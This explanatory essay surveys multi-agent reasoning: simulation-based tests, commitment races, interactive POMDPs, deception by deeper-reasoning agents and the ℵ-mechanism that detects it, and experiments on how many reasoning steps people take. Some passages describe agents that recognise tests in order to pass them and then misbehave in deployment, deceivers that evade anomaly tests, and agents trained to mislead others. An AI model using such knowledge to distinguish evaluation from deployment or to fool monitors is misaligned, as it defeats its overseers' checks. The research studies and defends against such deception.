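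Alice does better if she can also trust Bob partially, in which case each gains 10 from cooperation and cheating takes only 25 from her. Full trust is then better only if Bob's program cooperates at least 75/85 of the time, or about 88 per cent. Bob prefers full trust, so he usually submits a program that cooperates about that often. With a price of 2, only 8 per cent of the time does he submit one that always cheats, and both sides profit on average.

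### Tests that depend on a false belief

In these games, the simulated program must be unable to tell that it is in a test, or unable to act on that knowledge. A tester is therefore in much the same position as the predictor in Armstrong's essay. The tester learns something useful only if the program mistakes the test for reality or can't rule out that it is real.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) examines agents that may face several tests in a row and are deployed only if they behave well in all of them. An agent that misbehaves 10 per cent of the time has about a 12 per cent chance of passing twenty tests. Testing also gives an agent with bad aims a reason to behave well most of the time, since it can't tell a test from deployment. Both effects disappear if the agent can recognise tests, because it can then pass every one and misbehave afterwards.

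The tester can also be deceived. Kovařík and colleagues note that the other side might supply fake source code, or change the code after sharing it. Alice then also has to estimate the probability that the program she tested is the one she is about to deal with, which she can't learn from the test.

A tester doesn't have to lie if the agents know that simulations are taking place and are unsure only whether they are in one. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, imagine two programs that face a prisoner's dilemma once. Before they act, a device shows them a simulation of themselves in the same situation. If there is only one simulation, programs that see it know that they are real, and both cheat. But suppose the simulated programs also watch a simulation, and so do the programs inside that one. Each time, there is a 1 per cent chance that the device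 runs no further simulation, so the chain ends eventually.

A program that has watched some simulations still doesn't know whether others are watching it. Suppose both programs cooperate unless they have seen someone cheat, and the payoffs are the same as in the earlier prisoner's dilemmas. A program that has seen no cheating assigns a probability of 0.01 to being real. If it cheats and is real, it gets 1.5. If it cheats and is simulated, the programs above it see the cheating, and the real ones end up with 0. Cheating is therefore worth 0.015 on average, while cooperating is worth 1.

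Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is equivalent to repeating the game indefinitely, with the deepest simulation as the first round. It therefore has the same drawbacks as repeated games. Mutual cheating is still an equilibrium, and so are lopsided outcomes in which one program must accept being cheated at regular intervals. If everyone knows the maximum number of simulations, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma unravels backward from the last round.

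They concede that the copies may be hard to keep indistinguishable in practice. If two donors each give a trusted third party a short program that decides how much to donate, each program has access only to the numbers it receives. A program that makes the payment from its owner's online bank account can also observe its surroundings, so the third party would have to imitate the bank. Both donors must also trust the third party to run the device as promised.

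### Choosing a policy in advance

An agent could avoid asking whether it is real, or whether what it has just heard is true, by choosing a policy beforehand and following it wherever it finds itself. Updateless decision theory (UDT) picks the policy that does best according to the agent's prior, before the agent observes anything. In the counterfactual mugging, the agent commits to paying if the coin lands tails, because that policy wins it the larger sum if the coin lands heads. The agent follows the same policy in the simulation and in reality, so the lie to the simulated agent makes no difference. But the policy still depends on the prior, and in the distrustful version of Newcomb's problem the agent again has to compare *h* with *d*.

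Abram Demski, in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, argues that this approach doesn't extend cleanly to several agents. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who has irrevocably decided never to swerve beats anyone who responds to that fact, but if both drivers decide this in advance, they crash. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision," because each driver wants to settle on a policy before the other does, so neither can look at what the other has chosen.

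It might help if the agents had similar priors, since each could then work out what the other would choose. Demski thinks it is reasonable to assume a common prior when a single agent coordinates with itself, but not when several agents coordinate. People's expectations agree fairly well because they have learned from the same world for a long time, and an agent that sets aside what it has learned loses this advantage. A whole policy is also harder to choose than a single action, and the pressure to commit first leaves less time to think.

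Demski concludes that agents probably have to learn which equilibrium they are in. He also notes that in one of the best available models of cooperation between updateless agents, each agent in effect cooperates until the other cheats, then cheats forever. As with the nested simulations, this supports many equilibria, and the agents can't tell from it which one to expect.

### Commitment races

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a danger for agents that care only about the consequences of their actions. Such agents ignore whether someone maliciously created their present situation. They give in to a binding threat whenever giving in does less harm than resisting, so others gain by threatening them before they can make a threat of their own.

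Suppose two agents have to divide 10. Each can commit to demanding 7 before it knows what the other has done, or it can wait. If both wait, they get 5 each. If only one commits, it gets 7 and the other accepts 3. If both commit, their demands are incompatible and they get nothing. When the other agent commits with probability *r*, committing yields 7(1 − *r*) on average and waiting yields 3*r* + 5(1 − *r*). These are equal at *r* = 0.4. If both commit with this probability, they are in equilibrium, but they get nothing 16 per cent of the time and average 4.2 each, whereas they would get 5 each if neither could commit. There are also two equilibria in which one agent always commits and the other always waits, but the payoffs don't determine which agent should give way.

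The ability to make commitments can help as well as harm. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of an AI system that commits to cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma if and only if the other system has made the same commitment. If both make it, neither can gain by cheating. But the agenda also warns that several parties could lock in incompatible demands.

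An agent that commits early may not have thought of the possibility that makes its commitment disastrous. *Open-minded updatelessness* distinguishes between agents that keep to a plan based on their original list of possibilities and open-minded agents, which can revise the plan when they become aware of new ones. For example, an open-minded agent can revise a plan that it made before it had thought of an accomplice at the back door. But an opponent can exploit this by choosing which new possibilities to point out. If the agent committed to ignoring threats before it had thought of a particular threat, describing that threat may be enough to make it reconsider.

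## Simulations: agents that model each other to a fixed depth

A programmer can give an agent a model of its opponent, which contains a simpler model of the agent, and so on for a fixed number of layers. Unlike a reflective oracle or an infinite hierarchy of beliefs, this can be implemented in a real program. In *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) rank it as the most sophisticated of five ways to deal with an opponent whose behaviour changes, the least sophisticated being to ignore the changes. By running such agents against each other, researchers can measure how much an extra layer helps and what an agent with more layers can do to one with fewer.

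### The recursive modelling method

Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Edmund Durfee developed an early version, the recursive modelling method, in the 1990s. The agent writes down its own payoffs, the payoffs it thinks the other agent has, the payoffs it thinks the other agent ascribes to it, and so on. Where its knowledge runs out, it can assume that the agent at that layer is equally likely to take any action. It then works back up, finding the best response at each layer, until it reaches its own decision. (The bottom-up solution for influence diagrams uses the same kind of recursion.)

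This works for a single decision, but an agent that meets the same opponent repeatedly also has to update its model of the opponent and plan several moves ahead. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) added both.

### Planning with another agent in the state

They started from a standard model of planning by one agent that can't see the state of the world directly, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations, the probability *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) that action *a* turns state *s* into *s*′, the probability *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) that the agent then observes *o*, and a reward for each state and action. The agent keeps a probability *b*(*s*) for each state. After each action and observation, its new probabilities are

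*b*′(*s*′) = *β* · *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) · Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) · *b*(*s*),

where the sum runs over the old states and *β* makes the results add up to 1.

In the usual example, there is a tiger behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gains 10, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening costs 1. When the agent listens, it hears the growl from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. With one move left, the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90 per cent sure that the tiger is behind the other one. A single growl isn't enough, but two from the same side make the agent 97 per cent sure.

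Now suppose a second agent faces the same doors, and the tiger moves to a random side whenever anyone opens one. The first agent could treat the second as noise, as if doors sometimes opened by themselves. An interactive POMDP instead makes the second agent part of the uncertain state. For an agent *i* of depth *l*, each state is a pair,

*ISᵢ,ₗ* = *S* × *Mⱼ,ₗ₋₁*,

made up of a state of the world from *S* and a model of the other agent *j* from *Mⱼ,ₗ₋₁*. That set contains simple rules, such as "*j* acts at random", and types of depth *l* − 1 or less. Each type consists of *j*'s beliefs together with its possible actions, observations and payoffs. An agent of depth 0 has beliefs only about the world and treats everyone else as noise. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also assume that no agent can see into another's mind or change it directly, so a deceiver has to work through what its victim observes.

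After each round, agent *i* does the following for every state and every belief *j* might have had. It works out what *j* would have done, predicts how both actions change the world, and checks the prediction against its own observation. It also works out what *j* would have observed and how *j* would have updated. If *i* is unsure only of the world and of *j*'s beliefs, the new probability of the pair (*s*′, *b*′ⱼ) is

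*b*′ᵢ(*s*′, *b*′ⱼ) = *β* Σ *b*ᵢ(*s*, *b*ⱼ) · *P*(*a*ⱼ | *b*ⱼ) · *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) · *O*ᵢ(*s*′, *a*, *o*ᵢ) · *O*ⱼ(*s*′, *a*, *o*ⱼ) · *τ*(*b*ⱼ, *a*ⱼ, *o*ⱼ, *b*′ⱼ).

The sum runs over the old states *s*, *j*'s old beliefs *b*ⱼ, *j*'s actions *a*ⱼ and *j*'s observations *o*ⱼ. The pair of actions is *a*, and *τ* is 1 if observing *o*ⱼ would change *j*'s belief from *b*ⱼ to *b*′ⱼ, and 0 otherwise. To find *P*(*a*ⱼ | *b*ⱼ), agent *i* has to solve *j*'s planning problem, and to find *τ* it has to run *j*'s update. If *j* also models *i*, *j*'s update includes running *i*'s update as *j* models it, and so on down to depth 0.

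Suppose neither agent knows where the tiger is, and *i* knows this about *j*. Agent *i* listens and hears a growl from the left but no door creak. It infers that *j* listened too, since listening is best for an undecided agent. It is now 85 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left. The probability that *j* also heard the growl from the left is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, so *i* thinks *j* probably also believes the tiger is on the left.

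Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared this agent with one that treats *j* as noise. With one move left, both do equally well. With two left, the modelling agent does better because it knows that *j* will behave differently on the last move. With three left, it also gains from tracking *j*'s beliefs. In one case it gives a 97 per cent probability that *j* will listen, while the noise model always gives 80 per cent. The modelling agent can also treat a creaking door as evidence that the tiger has moved, and may then open a door it previously thought dangerous. But *j* has no reason to mislead anyone in this game, and *i* knows everything about *j* except its beliefs.

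### How fast the models multiply

If everyone in the stranger example expresses probabilities in tenths, your first-layer belief, the chance that the stranger is a cheat, can take 11 values. A second-layer belief assigns probabilities to 22 cases, each combining a fact (cheat or honest) with one of the 11 beliefs he might hold. There are 44,352,165 ways to spread ten tenths over those cases. A third-layer belief combines each fact with each of those second-layer beliefs, which gives 88,704,330 cases and about 8 × 10⁷² possible third-layer beliefs.

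One such belief is easy to write down, because ten tenths can cover at most ten cases, but it is difficult to plan a response to every belief the stranger might hold.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that if an agent considers at most *M* models at each level, solving its problem at depth *l* requires solving on the order of *Mˡ* ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, depth 3 requires about a thousand. Even one POMDP can be hard to solve. Planning a fixed number of steps ahead is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Computer scientists don't expect to find a fast method for all such problems. Planning without a time limit is undecidable, so no program can solve every case. Both results hold even when there is only one agent. Nesting multiplies the number of hard problems, and if it never ends, a program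 can only approach the right action in the limit.

These results concern the worst case, and approximations may do much better. Perez Barrenechea (2007), in *Anytime Point Based Approximations for Interactive POMDPs*, considers exact solutions unfeasible in all but the simplest settings. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, track a random sample of the possible models, with samples of further models nested inside them. This limits the growth in beliefs but not in possible plans. Doshi et al. group models that are likely to behave alike and keep a few representatives of them. In the trust example, this could reduce an enormous number of possible listeners to those who trust the message and those who don't.

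Sampling is riskier against a deceiver. If you think one stranger in a thousand has an especially devious plan, a random sample of 100 models will leave that plan out about 90 per cent of the time. If you then meet such a stranger, your working beliefs lack a grain of truth, even though your full prior had one.

### More depth does not settle the answer

Even an agent with unlimited computing power has to choose how deeply to reason about other agents. In the trust example, half of all strangers are cheats. Honest strangers lose nothing by sending a certain message, while a cheat loses 1 by forging it and gains 5 if the forgery works. Suppose each player expects the other to reason exactly one layer less deeply.

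- A listener of depth 0 takes the message at face value and trusts whoever sends it.
- A cheat of depth 1 expects this and forges the message, for a gain of 5 − 1 = 4.
- A listener of depth 2 expects every cheat to forge it. The message then tells her nothing, and trusting would lose her 1 on average, so she refuses.
- A cheat of depth 3 expects a refusal. Forging would lose him 1, so he stays silent.
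- A listener of depth 4 expects only honest strangers to send the message, so she trusts it.

A cheat of depth 5 therefore forges it again, and the pattern repeats every four levels, so a listener of depth 100 trusts the message but one of depth 102 refuses it. For the two firms choosing their outputs, each further layer brought the answer closer to a single value, but here the answers cycle. A later version of the recursive modelling method adds layers until the answers converge or start to repeat, but finding the cycle doesn't determine what the listener should do.

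Nor does a deeper listener always do better. These are her average gains per stranger:

| | Cheats of depth 1 (forge) | Cheats of depth 3 (stay silent) |
|---|---|---|
| Listener of depth 0 or 4 (trusts) | −1 | 2 |
| Listener of depth 2 (refuses) | 0 | 0 |

Against cheats of depth 1, a listener of depth 4 loses as much as a listener of depth 0, the most naive kind, because she has prepared for a subtler opponent. She also behaves just like a listener of depth 0, so someone watching her can't tell that she has reasoned at all.

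She could allow for several depths at once. The earlier equilibrium calculation implies that she should trust the message if fewer than two-thirds of cheats forge it. But she needs to know how many cheats reason to each depth, and she can't work that out from the payoffs.

### How a deeper agent deceives a shallower one

An agent of fixed depth can't represent an opponent deeper than itself. The opponent's model contains the agent, so an agent that represented the opponent would have to contain a model of itself being modelled, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the resulting impossibility to Gödel's theorem. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, study how a deeper agent can exploit this limit, and whether the shallower one can defend itself. They count an agent's plan as deceptive if it meets four conditions:

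1. The deceiver expects at least as much from this plan as from any other.
2. For some period, the victim considers a false description of the deceiver at least as likely as the true one.
3. The false belief leads the victim to do something worse for itself than it would have done if it had seen through the plan.
4. The deceiver reasons more deeply than the victim, so the victim can't recognise the plan as deceptive.

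The victim can't calculate what it would have done with more insight, so Alon and colleagues estimate its loss by comparing what it received with what it had expected. Their definition of deception requires the deceiver to reason at greater depth than the victim, so it covers only lies that the victim's model can't represent. It excludes a cheat who lies to you in the equilibrium with forged messages, because there you know exactly how often cheats lie.

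The main simulation uses a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money that way, and if the receiver refuses, both get nothing.

Alon and colleagues number depths from −1, so the depths given here are one higher than theirs. There are three kinds of depth 0 sender. One makes random offers. The other two are selfish and want to keep more than a minimum, which is 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other. They start with offers close to zero and offer more after a refusal. A receiver of depth 1 knows about the three kinds and tries to work out which it has met. It recognises a selfish sender from a very low first offer, and keeps refusing until the sender won't go any higher. It can't influence a random sender by refusing, so it accepts whatever that sender offers.

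A sender of depth 2 is also selfish, but it can simulate the receiver. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which a selfish sender of depth 0 would be very unlikely to make. The receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver goes on accepting them, because a random sender might offer anything. The receiver holds this false belief for all 12 rounds. On average, the sender keeps 40 per cent more than the receiver expects if its minimum is 0.1, and 70 per cent more if its minimum is 0.5.

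This trick works only if the receiver's list of possible senders includes a random one, and the programmers put one there. Alon and colleagues argue that deception doesn't depend on this particular type, because a deceiver can imitate any type if being treated as that type would suit it better than being treated as itself.

### Noticing deception without understanding it

The receiver goes wrong because Bayes's rule only compares the types on the receiver's list. The rule raises the probability of whichever type fits best, even if none fits well.

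Suppose the sender offers 0.5 once and then 0.1 eleven times. The chance that a random sender would offer 0.1 or less eleven times in a row is (2/11)¹¹, or about 1 in 140 million. This is more informative than the chance of the exact sequence, about 1 in 3 trillion, which gives the receiver no reason to rule out a random sender because every other sequence is equally unlikely. The receiver can calculate the chance of such a run of low offers from its model of a random sender alone, so a shallow agent can notice that something is wrong even if it can't model the deceiver.

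Alon and colleagues also argue that successful deception must leave such a trace. If the deceiver behaved exactly like the type it imitates, the victim would respond correctly and earn what it expected. To take more, the deceiver has to depart from that behaviour at some point.

This argument has a gap. A sender with a minimum of 0.1 may gain even by making truly random offers, because a receiver who knew its type would hold out for more. Such offers contain nothing unusual, and Alon and colleagues accept that a perfect imitator would escape detection.

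Their defence, the ℵ-mechanism (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph), applies two kinds of test to every type on the list:

- *Is the behaviour typical?* If a type's actions don't depend on the past, the receiver compares how often each action occurred with how often it should have. Otherwise it simulates 200 sequences of offers from that type and compresses them, and the real sequence, with an ordinary file-compression program. A sender that keeps repeating itself produces a sequence that compresses too well.
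- *Is the reward typical?* The receiver simulates the total it should have earned from that type so far, and checks whether its actual total falls within the usual range.

The receiver permanently removes from the list any type that fails either test in any round. When no type is left, it concludes that the sender is outside its model and switches to a fallback policy, which in the ultimatum game is to refuse every later offer.

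The fallback punishes the receiver as well, but a deeper sender can simulate the receiver and predict the refusals. Alon and colleagues assume that the sender knows exactly how the tests work, which helps it evade them but also makes the threat effective. The threat doesn't deter an opponent that doesn't model the receiver. A random sender, for example, never changes its offers in response to a refusal.

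In the simulations, the deeper sender still pretends to be random, but must vary its offers and give more away. At one setting, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's falls by more than 40 per cent. With a stricter test for typical behaviour, the sender with a minimum of 0.1 triggers the alarm after six rounds, and the ratio still falls.

A smaller gap doesn't always mean the receiver earns more. Without the alarm, it earns about 0.1 per round from a deceiver. Against the sender with the low minimum, the best settings double this, while some others cut it by more than half. Against the sender with the high minimum, the receiver gains only at the loosest setting. At every other setting, the sender soon triggers the alarm, after which neither side earns anything. Alon and colleagues tried five values for the strictness of each test. Their text reports 50 runs for each combination,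 but a figure caption reports 20, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

### When each player sees through the last

The other simulation is a zero-sum game, which shows what happens when the victim is itself a deceiver. Chance picks one of two payoff tables and keeps it for 12 rounds. Ann picks a row, Bob picks a column, and Bob pays Ann the amount shown (a negative amount means that she pays him):

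| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Bob doesn't know which table is in use, and the players learn their payoffs only at the end. Suppose table 1 is in use and Ann knows this.

At depth 0, Ann assumes that Bob chooses at random, so the top row is worth 2 to her and the bottom row only 2/3. She plays the top row. At depth 1, Bob infers from this that they are using table 1 and picks the middle column, where he loses nothing.

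At depth 2, Ann foresees this and plays the bottom row, as someone would in table 2. This fools Bob into picking the left column, and he pays her 4. The average difference between their rewards in such games is 7 points. But at depth 3, Bob realises that Ann is bluffing when she plays the bottom row, so he picks the right column and she pays him 2. She can't model a Bob who recognises her bluff, so she attributes his strange choices to random error and keeps losing.

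Alon and colleagues then give Ann the alarm. She can't test her rewards, because she doesn't see them, but she can tell that Bob picks the right-hand column far more often than any version of Bob she can model would. She then falls back on the row with the better worst case, which in table 1 is the top row. She can't get less than 0 there, while the bottom row could lose her 2. Bob's best reply is the middle column, and both players get 0.

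The fallback does much less harm here than in the ultimatum game. Ann returns to honest play and stops losing at once, whereas the receiver in the ultimatum game gives up everything it could still have earned. How well a shallow agent can defend itself therefore depends on whether the game has a safe move.

The defence is also predictable, so deeper agents could manipulate it. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) admit this in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, an earlier version of the study, though they expect the fallback to limit how far those agents can go. They haven't tested it against deceivers several layers deeper than the victim. It also doesn't prevent a betrayal in the last round, when the victim can no longer retaliate.

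### False alarms and unfounded suspicion

In the ultimatum game, the receiver sometimes meets a sender who really is random, and the reward test can flag that sender by mistake. At a loose setting, the test accepts any total between the 10th and 90th percentiles of what a random sender would produce, so a random sender has about a one-in-five chance of failing in any given round. The receiver repeats the test every round and treats any failure as permanent, so these errors accumulate. The chance of a false alarm stays below one-half at the loosest settings but is close to 1 at the strictest. Alon and colleagues call the mechanism "overly aggressive".

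These errors are expensive. The receiver should earn 0.5 per round from a random sender, and even with loose tests it earns only about 0.4. Suppose that one setting could achieve this figure and also raise earnings against deceivers from 0.1 to 0.2. The alarm would then pay for itself only if more than half of all senders were deceivers. Where most people are honest, the receiver might do better to accept being cheated now and then. (This leaves out any deceivers whom the alarm scares away altogether.)

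The receiver can't learn from the alarm why its model failed. In their simulation, Alon and colleagues assume that the model's only flaw is its limited depth, so an anomaly always means a more sophisticated opponent. In real life the other person may be clumsy, have unusual tastes, or differ from what the agent's prior led it to expect, so a receiver that treats every anomaly as an attack will punish people who meant no harm. The reward test even flags an opponent who is more generous than expected, unless it is adjusted to ignore higher-than-expected rewards.

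Alon and colleagues connect this with paranoia. One existing explanation, which some of them developed in 2023, is over-mentalising, in which a paranoid person attributes too much strategic thought to others. The false alarms suggest another explanation, since an agent with a very simple picture of other minds can become just as suspicious if its tests are too strict. The simulation shows that this mechanism could produce unfounded suspicion, but only clinical evidence could show that it does so in people.

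Reasoning too deeply can also cause suspicion. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which deep reasoning about others during a cooperative task creates false beliefs that they intend harm. Shallow reasoning risks missing real malice, while deeper reasoning takes time and energy. An agent therefore has to decide how deeply to reason before it starts, and the paper points out that there may be no correct depth when opponents vary in theirs. In the trust example, a listener of depth 2 refuses every message. If the cheats have stopped sending messages, she turns away only honest people and misses a gain of 4 from each.

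### Diminishing returns

Researchers have also used simulations to measure how much depth helps. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, report Harmen de Weerd's finding that agents with first-order or second-order theory of mind outperform shallower opponents, but that the benefit beyond the second order is small. First-order agents reason about what others believe, and second-order agents also reason about what others believe about beliefs.

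This is compatible with the zero-sum game, where every extra layer changes who wins, because the programmers of that game made each player exactly one layer deeper than its opponent and gave it the right model of that opponent. If an agent doesn't know its opponent's depth, an extra layer can make its model worse, as it does for the listener of depth 4 who meets a cheat of depth 1. The useful depth therefore depends on who else is playing, and only experiments can show how deeply people reason.

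Aitchison and colleagues limited their own agents to the second order and found that this was enough for deception. In their game, some players try to rescue a general and another tries to shoot him, while the players' loyalties are hidden. During training, the would-be killer earned a bonus for misleading others about its role. The bonus depended on

*ρ* = (probability that a killer would take this action) / (average probability that the player would take it, given what the observer believes about its role).

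An observer who follows Bayes's rule multiplies its probability that the player is the killer by *ρ*, and the bonus was −log *ρ*. For example, if a killer would take an action 10 per cent of the time and the observer expects the player to take it 20 per cent of the time, *ρ* is one-half. Taking that action halves the observer's suspicion and earns a bonus of about 0.69. To calculate the bonus, the killer has to estimate what the observer has seen and what the observer thinks the killer has seen. Shooting the general looks incriminating only to an observer who knows that the killer can see the general there. Agents trained with this bonus deceived the others effectively and also did better at the game.

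## Experiments: how many layers people and language models use

Simulated agents reason to whatever depth the programmer sets. To find out how deeply people reason, experimenters use games in which each further layer of "I think that you think" leads to a different choice. Most experimenters start, as the simulations do, with an assumption about how players of depth 0 choose, then work out the best response at each further depth. A subject's choice then indicates how deeply she reasoned, but it doesn't distinguish someone who can't think any further from someone who expects the other players to stop.

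### Two-thirds of the average

In Nagel's *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), each person in a group of 15 to 18 picked a number from 0 to 100. The person closest to a target won 20 German marks, about $13. The target was the group's average multiplied by a number that everyone knew, which was two-thirds for 67 subjects, one-half for 48 and four-thirds for 51.

Suppose the multiplier is two-thirds. If you expect the others to pick at random, you expect an average of 50 and should pick 33.3. If you expect them to have worked this out too, you should pick 22.2, and if you expect them to have worked that out, 14.8. After ten steps you would pick about 0.9. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0.

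In the first round, nobody with a multiplier below 1 picked 0. When the multiplier was two-thirds, the average pick was 36.7. Almost half the picks were close to the numbers reached by taking one or two steps of reasoning from 50, and no more than one in ten reflected three steps or more. Anyone who had carried out ten steps would have lost, because two-thirds of the average was about 24.5, which is close to the number reached in two steps.

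Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each. The numbers fell quickly, and when the multiplier was one-half, more than half the picks in the last round were below 1. Two steps of reasoning remained the most common depth throughout, counting from the previous round's average instead of from 50. Nagel found that about 73 per cent of the changes fit a simpler rule, in which people whose pick had been too high relative to the previous average aimed lower next time, and people whose pick had been too low aimed higher. A group can therefore approach an equilibrium without anyone reasoning more deeply.

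The count also depends on where the reasoning starts. A player could start from 100 and see that the target can't exceed 66.7. Nobody sensible will pick more than that, so the target can't exceed 44.4, and by the same reasoning it can't exceed 29.6. Counted this way, a pick of 22 takes three steps instead of two. Nagel rejects 100 as most subjects' starting point, partly because it can't explain the picks when the multiplier is four-thirds.

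### Asking for money

*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduced a game with a more obvious starting point. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. The natural request is 20, the best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on.

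The subjects were 108 economics students at Tel Aviv University who had not studied game theory. The last column below gives the average earnings from each request against this group, calculated from their choices.

| Request | Steps from 20 | Equilibrium (%) | Students (%) | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 10 | 12 | 20.2 |
| 18 | 2 | 15 | 30 | 20.4 |
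| 17 | 3 | 20 | 32 | 23.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 25 | 6 | 22.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 25 | 1 | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 0 | 13 | 11.0 to 14.2 |

Three-quarters of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19. Afterwards, Arad and Rubinstein had the students explain their choices in writing. Almost all of those who had asked for 17, 18 or 19 described step-by-step reasoning, but only one student described four steps and nobody described more. Most of the lower requests seem to have been guesses.

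Students may have stopped at 17 because each step gives up another certain shekel. In a second version, with 53 students, every number except 20 guaranteed the same 17 shekels, so further steps gave up no guaranteed money. The students still took no more than three steps. Arad and Rubinstein infer that people stop because they don't expect others to go beyond two steps. This is possible, but the experiment didn't measure what the students expected. Other economists have since replicated the basic result, but found that the step-by-step model failed in several games with a very similar structure.

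### A ring of four players

Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, measured depth without assuming how a player of depth 0 behaves. Four players form a ring. Each player's payoff depends on their own action and the next player's, and player 4's depends on their own and player 1's. Player 4 has one action that is best whatever player 1 does.

Each subject played every position in two such games, which differed only in player 4's payoffs. A rational subject changes her action between the games when she is player 4. If she also expects player 4 to be rational, she changes it as player 3 too. If she expects player 3 to reason in this way, she also changes it as player 2, and if she expects player 2 to do the same, she changes it as player 1. A subject who changes her action in more positions is therefore reasoning through more layers.

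Of Kneeland's subjects, 93 per cent were rational, 71 per cent also believed that others were rational, 44 per cent also believed that others held that belief, and 22 per cent had at least one further layer. Kneeland's *Supplement to "Identifying Higher-Order Rationality"* (2015) lists the choices of all 116 subjects. The choices of 79 subjects matched one of the four patterns exactly, and Kneeland assigned another 30 subjects to the nearest pattern by allowing for mistakes.

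The method assumes that subjects who don't reason far enough to notice the change in player 4's payoffs will act the same way in both games. But when the economists Lim and Xiong gave subjects two identical ring games, more than three-quarters changed at least one action. Some of the changes that Kneeland attributed to deeper reasoning may therefore be inconsistent play.

### The cognitive hierarchy model

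In the step-by-step calculations above, a player of depth *k* expects everyone else to have depth *k* − 1. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, instead have her expect a mixture of all the shallower depths. They assume that the proportion of people who carry out *k* steps is

*f*(*k*) = exp(−*τ*) · *τᵏ* / *k*!,

where *τ* is the average number of steps. A player of depth *k* knows how common the shallower depths are relative to each other, but thinks that nobody else reasons as deeply as she does. She therefore gives each shallower depth *h* the probability

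*f*(*h*) / (*f*(0) + *f*(1) + … + *f*(*k* − 1)).

If *τ* is 1.5, about 22 per cent of people have depth 0, 33 per cent have depth 1 and 25 per cent have depth 2. In the guessing game, a player of depth 2 thinks that 40 per cent of the others have depth 0 and 60 per cent have depth 1. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and picks 26.7, instead of the 22.2 that the simpler model predicts. A player of depth 3 picks 23.9 instead of 14.8. The predicted average is about 33.5, not far from the 36.7 in Nagel's sessions.

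The picks hardly change after the first few steps, so thinking further gains a player little. A deep player in this model also always takes into account that most people are shallow, unlike the simulated listener of depth 4 that lost to the simplest cheats.

In 24 data sets from guessing games, the median estimate of *τ* was 1.61, and values between 1 and 2 fit the results of nearly 100 games of various kinds. The model does badly when only two people play the guessing game. The lower of two numbers is always closer to two-thirds of their average, so everyone who thinks even one step ahead should pick 0, but far fewer people do so than the model predicts. A good fit also doesn't show that people think this way, and Arad and Rubinstein found no sign of such mixtures in their students' explanations.

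### Unable to go further, or expecting others to stop

Someone who can reason ten steps ahead but expects everyone else to reason only one step ahead will act like a player of depth 2. A person's choice therefore gives only a lower limit on how deeply they can reason.

In 2016 Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta separated a player's own reasoning limit from her beliefs about others. In their theory, a player keeps reasoning as long as another step seems worth the effort. She then acts on the depth she has reached or one more than the depth she expects of her opponent, whichever is smaller. They tested this with a variant of the money request game. As Chen, Fong and Lin (2023) describe in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, subjects learned whether their opponents studied the humanities or mathematics and science, or whether they had scored high or low on a test. Alaoui and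 Penta also varied the reward for undercutting the opponent. Subjects reasoned further when the reward was larger and when they thought their opponent more sophisticated, so an ordinary choice doesn't show how many steps a person is able to reason.

If low expectations of others fully explained why people stop reasoning early, people would reason through every step against an opponent they knew to be rational. Chen and colleagues tested this with 293 students in Taiwan, who played ring games and a two-person guessing game. In one condition, students played against computers. The instructions said that the computers tried to earn as much as possible, believed that the students did too, and believed that the students knew this about them. In the other condition, students played against choices that other students had made earlier.

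When students played against the computers, the share who reached the greatest measurable depth rose from 16 to 30 per cent in the guessing game and from 15 to 25 per cent in the ring games. Expectations therefore matter, but most students still did not reach that depth, and the most common depth in the guessing game was 1 in both conditions. Chen and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bosch-Rosa and Meissner in which each subject played both sides of a guessing game and received both payoffs. Beliefs about other people were irrelevant in that experiment, but 69 per cent of the subjects still failed to find the best pair of numbers.

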